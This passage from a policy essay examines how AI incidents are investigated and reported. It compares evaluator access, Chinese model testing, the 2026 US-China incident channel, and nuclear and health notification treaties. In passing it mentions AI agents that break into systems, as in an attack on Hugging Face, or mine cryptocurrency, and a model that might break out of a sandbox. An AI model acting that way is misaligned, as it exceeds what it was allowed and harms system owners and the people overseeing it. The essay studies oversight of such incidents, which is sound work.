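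The company would write much of the contract that decides what embedded evaluators can keep and publish. If they work on the terms that OpenAI gave METR, the public will learn only what the company is willing to release. No freedom-of-information law applies to a private research group, and an evaluator who reads logs on a company's computers without keeping copies has no evidence to produce later. A better contract would let evaluators keep the evidence and publish their findings after a fixed period, except for details that attackers could use.

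Chinese regulators look at many models before release. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to complete a security assessment and file details of services that could influence public opinion. Under technical guidance from 2024, developers should prepare at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90 per cent of a sample of the answers are acceptable. Much of this testing concerns forbidden political content, though it also covers discrimination and privacy, so a model could pass and still be likely to break out of a sandbox.

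The authorities publish lists of registered services but not how each one performed, and CAICT, the government-affiliated institute, leaves out most models' names when it reports its own safety tests. The Chinese state therefore partly meets the first condition, since officials outside the company hold test results, but no law requires them to share those results. The rules also exempt models not offered to the public, including those used in internal research and by the armed forces.

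| Who examines the developer | What they can see | Can they publish without its consent? | Can they examine state-directed programmes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documents, the model and, if necessary, its source code | In part, but they must protect trade secrets | Not if the system is purely for defence or national security |
| UK AI Security Institute | Unreleased models by agreement, and any public model | Yes for public models; for others it depends on the agreement | They have no legal right to |
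| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Whatever the contract allows, perhaps training records and staff | It depends on the contract | Only if the government concerned agrees |
| Chinese regulators | Companies' filings and test answers before release | Probably, but they have no duty to | Not under the rules for public services |

None of these arrangements fully meets both conditions. The Commission can obtain evidence but does not have to publish it. AISI publishes a good deal, but it needs a developer's permission to see the most sensitive evidence. CAISI, the American centre that tests AI models, is subject to the Freedom of Information Act, as the NTSB is, but the Act exempts confidential business information, and no statute requires CAISI to release its files after two years.

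Legislators could copy that two-year rule. An agency that had investigated an AI incident would have to release its evidence after a set time, whether or not the developer or a foreign government had finished its own inquiry. The delay would give developers time to fix the flaw that caused the incident. The rule would not help with a classified programme, since even the Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified documents.

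### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Governments can also get information from each other. On September 20, 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country warn the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a channel for communication rather than anything like a treaty. He wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency".

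Five days later Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to it in Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical. The governments set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House announcement called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, while China's used "AI".

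Neither announcement defined an incident. Two days before the leaders met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not said who would staff the channel, which incidents would require a warning or what should happen after a warning. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident.

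The missing definition would matter most when an agent caused damage by accident. The same article cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if an agent got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. The channel could help if an official on one side knew whom to call and the person who answered was authorised to pass on the message. Without agreed criteria, the first call might come only after the victim had identified the agent.

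An undated proposal, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, gives one possible definition of a reportable incident. Governments would report within 48 hours if an AI system killed or seriously harmed more than one person, caused losses above $200,000, or seriously breached or disrupted critical infrastructure for more than an hour. A group of developers from both countries would review the reports.

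Even with these numbers, people could disagree about whether an incident met the threshold. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and someone would have had to estimate its cost within two days to know whether it passed $200,000. Alibaba's cryptocurrency-mining agent would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold, as would nearly every near miss.

The November talks did not settle these questions in public. On November 10, Bessent told a New York audience that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump then told NBC that they had agreed on "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum"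 meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The next day he spoke of "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that nobody had announced what they would contain, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, which is consistent with the channel but adds nothing to it.

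Bessent also said the leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is the only part of the reported outcome that clearly concerns state-directed programmes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. The agreement covers how armed forces use AI and, as Bessent described it, does not require either side to admit an accident.

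### Two older duties to warn other countries

After earlier disasters, governments accepted clearer duties to warn each other. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident dates from September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. It applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material may cross a border in amounts that matter for safety in another country. The government must then notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and add measurements and the likely cause as it learns them.

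The convention covers reactors, including military ones, and several other kinds of nuclear site and activity, but it lets each government decide whether to report an accident with a nuclear weapon. The IAEA cannot inspect a site to find out whether a government should have sent a notice, and there is no penalty for failing to send one.

The convention was tested in late September and early October 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. The IAEA asked governments in the region whether any event on their territory could explain it, and none reported one. Russia's weather service later confirmed high readings in the southern Urals, near Mayak, the plant where a waste tank had exploded in 1957. Rosatom, the state nuclear company, denied that any of its sites was responsible. In 2019 Olivier Masson and nearly 70 colleagues concluded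 from the pattern of measurements that the ruthenium had probably come from Mayak.

No government has admitted the release. Even if Mayak was the source, Russia could have argued that it had no duty to notify anyone, because the amounts that reached other countries were too small to harm people there. The duty applies only when an accident endangers people abroad, so a government can keep a serious accident secret if its effects across the border are mild. A channel for reporting AI incidents that threaten national security would have the same weakness.

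The International Health Regulations of 2005 go further, largely because of SARS. The disease appeared in southern China in November 2002, when international rules required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no treaty obligation to tell the World Health Organization about a new pneumonia. In early April 2003 the health minister said Beijing had 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, wrote to the media that one military hospital alone had 60. On April 20 the government raised Beijing's official total from 37 to 339 and dismissed the minister and the city's mayor.

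Beijing's military hospitals had not been passing their figures to the civilian health authorities as they should have. A rule that applied only to civilian hospitals would therefore have missed many of the patients. Similarly, an AI incident rule that exempts military laboratories would miss their accidents.

The new regulations replaced the short list of diseases with four questions about an outbreak: whether it is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it is likely to spread to other countries, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade because of it. If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing the event. The WHO may also act on press reports and other unofficial sources. When it asks a government about such a report, the government has 24 hours to give a first reply.

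COVID-19 tested both duties. On December 31, 2019, the WHO found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission and a report from an email service that tracks outbreaks. It asked the Chinese authorities for information on January 1 and received details of 44 cases on January 3, later than the rules allowed. The unofficial sources had alerted the WHO to the outbreak, but it still depended on the Chinese government for data about how the virus spread. It could not enter Wuhan without permission or punish a late answer.

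| Arrangement | What triggers a warning | Deadline | Who receives it | Can the recipient act on other sources? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear notification convention (1986) | A release that may matter for safety in another country | At once | Countries at risk and the IAEA | It can ask questions, but governments have no set time to answer |
| International Health Regulations (2005) | An outbreak that meets two of four criteria | 24 hours after assessment | The WHO | Yes, and the government has 24 hours to reply |
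| US-China channel (2026) | Not defined | Not defined | The other government | Not defined |

The health regulations offer the better model for AI, because a victim or a researcher may be the first to discover an AI accident. The two governments could agree that either may ask the other about an unexplained break-in and expect a reply within a day. This would be most useful when the developer had not yet realised that the agents were its own, as in the first days after the Hugging Face attack. The government being asked would also have to choose between admitting the incident and giving its rival an answer that might later prove false.

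### Why a warning may go no further

The US-China channel could work exactly as intended without informing the public of anything. Its main purpose is to stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, and only a few officials need to know about the accident for that. Governments will also send fewer warnings if they expect them to be made public. The undated proposal for a reporting system would make reports confidential, voluntary and free of penalties, on the grounds that two mistrustful governments probably would not agree to anything else.

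A government that receives a warning has its own reasons not to publish it. If it does, it may not receive any more. It may not want to reveal which of its systems the agent entered, or that its own security staff missed the intrusion. It may also have had a similar accident and want to avoid a public argument about whose laboratories are less careful.

Officials sometimes state such limits in advance. When the United States accepted the health regulations, it told the WHO that it would not pass on evidence of a health risk abroad if doing so would undermine its military operations. Even the WHO publicly praised China's openness in January 2020 while WHO officials complained in internal meetings that China was giving them too little information, according to recordings obtained by the Associated Press.

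The United States also kept quiet for years about the 1957 explosion at Mayak. The Soviet government had not warned the United States, but the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) collected reports of the accident within a few years. It did not publish them, although they would have embarrassed the country's main rival. The agency may have wanted to protect its informants. Ralph Nader, the consumer campaigner, suspected that officials had also wanted to avoid alarming people who lived near nuclear plants in the United States.

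An anti-nuclear group founded by Nader obtained the files, heavily censored, in 1977 through a Freedom of Information Act request. The Soviet government did not admit the explosion for another 12 years. As with flight MU5735, another government had held evidence of the accident, and the public saw it only after someone made a legal request for it.
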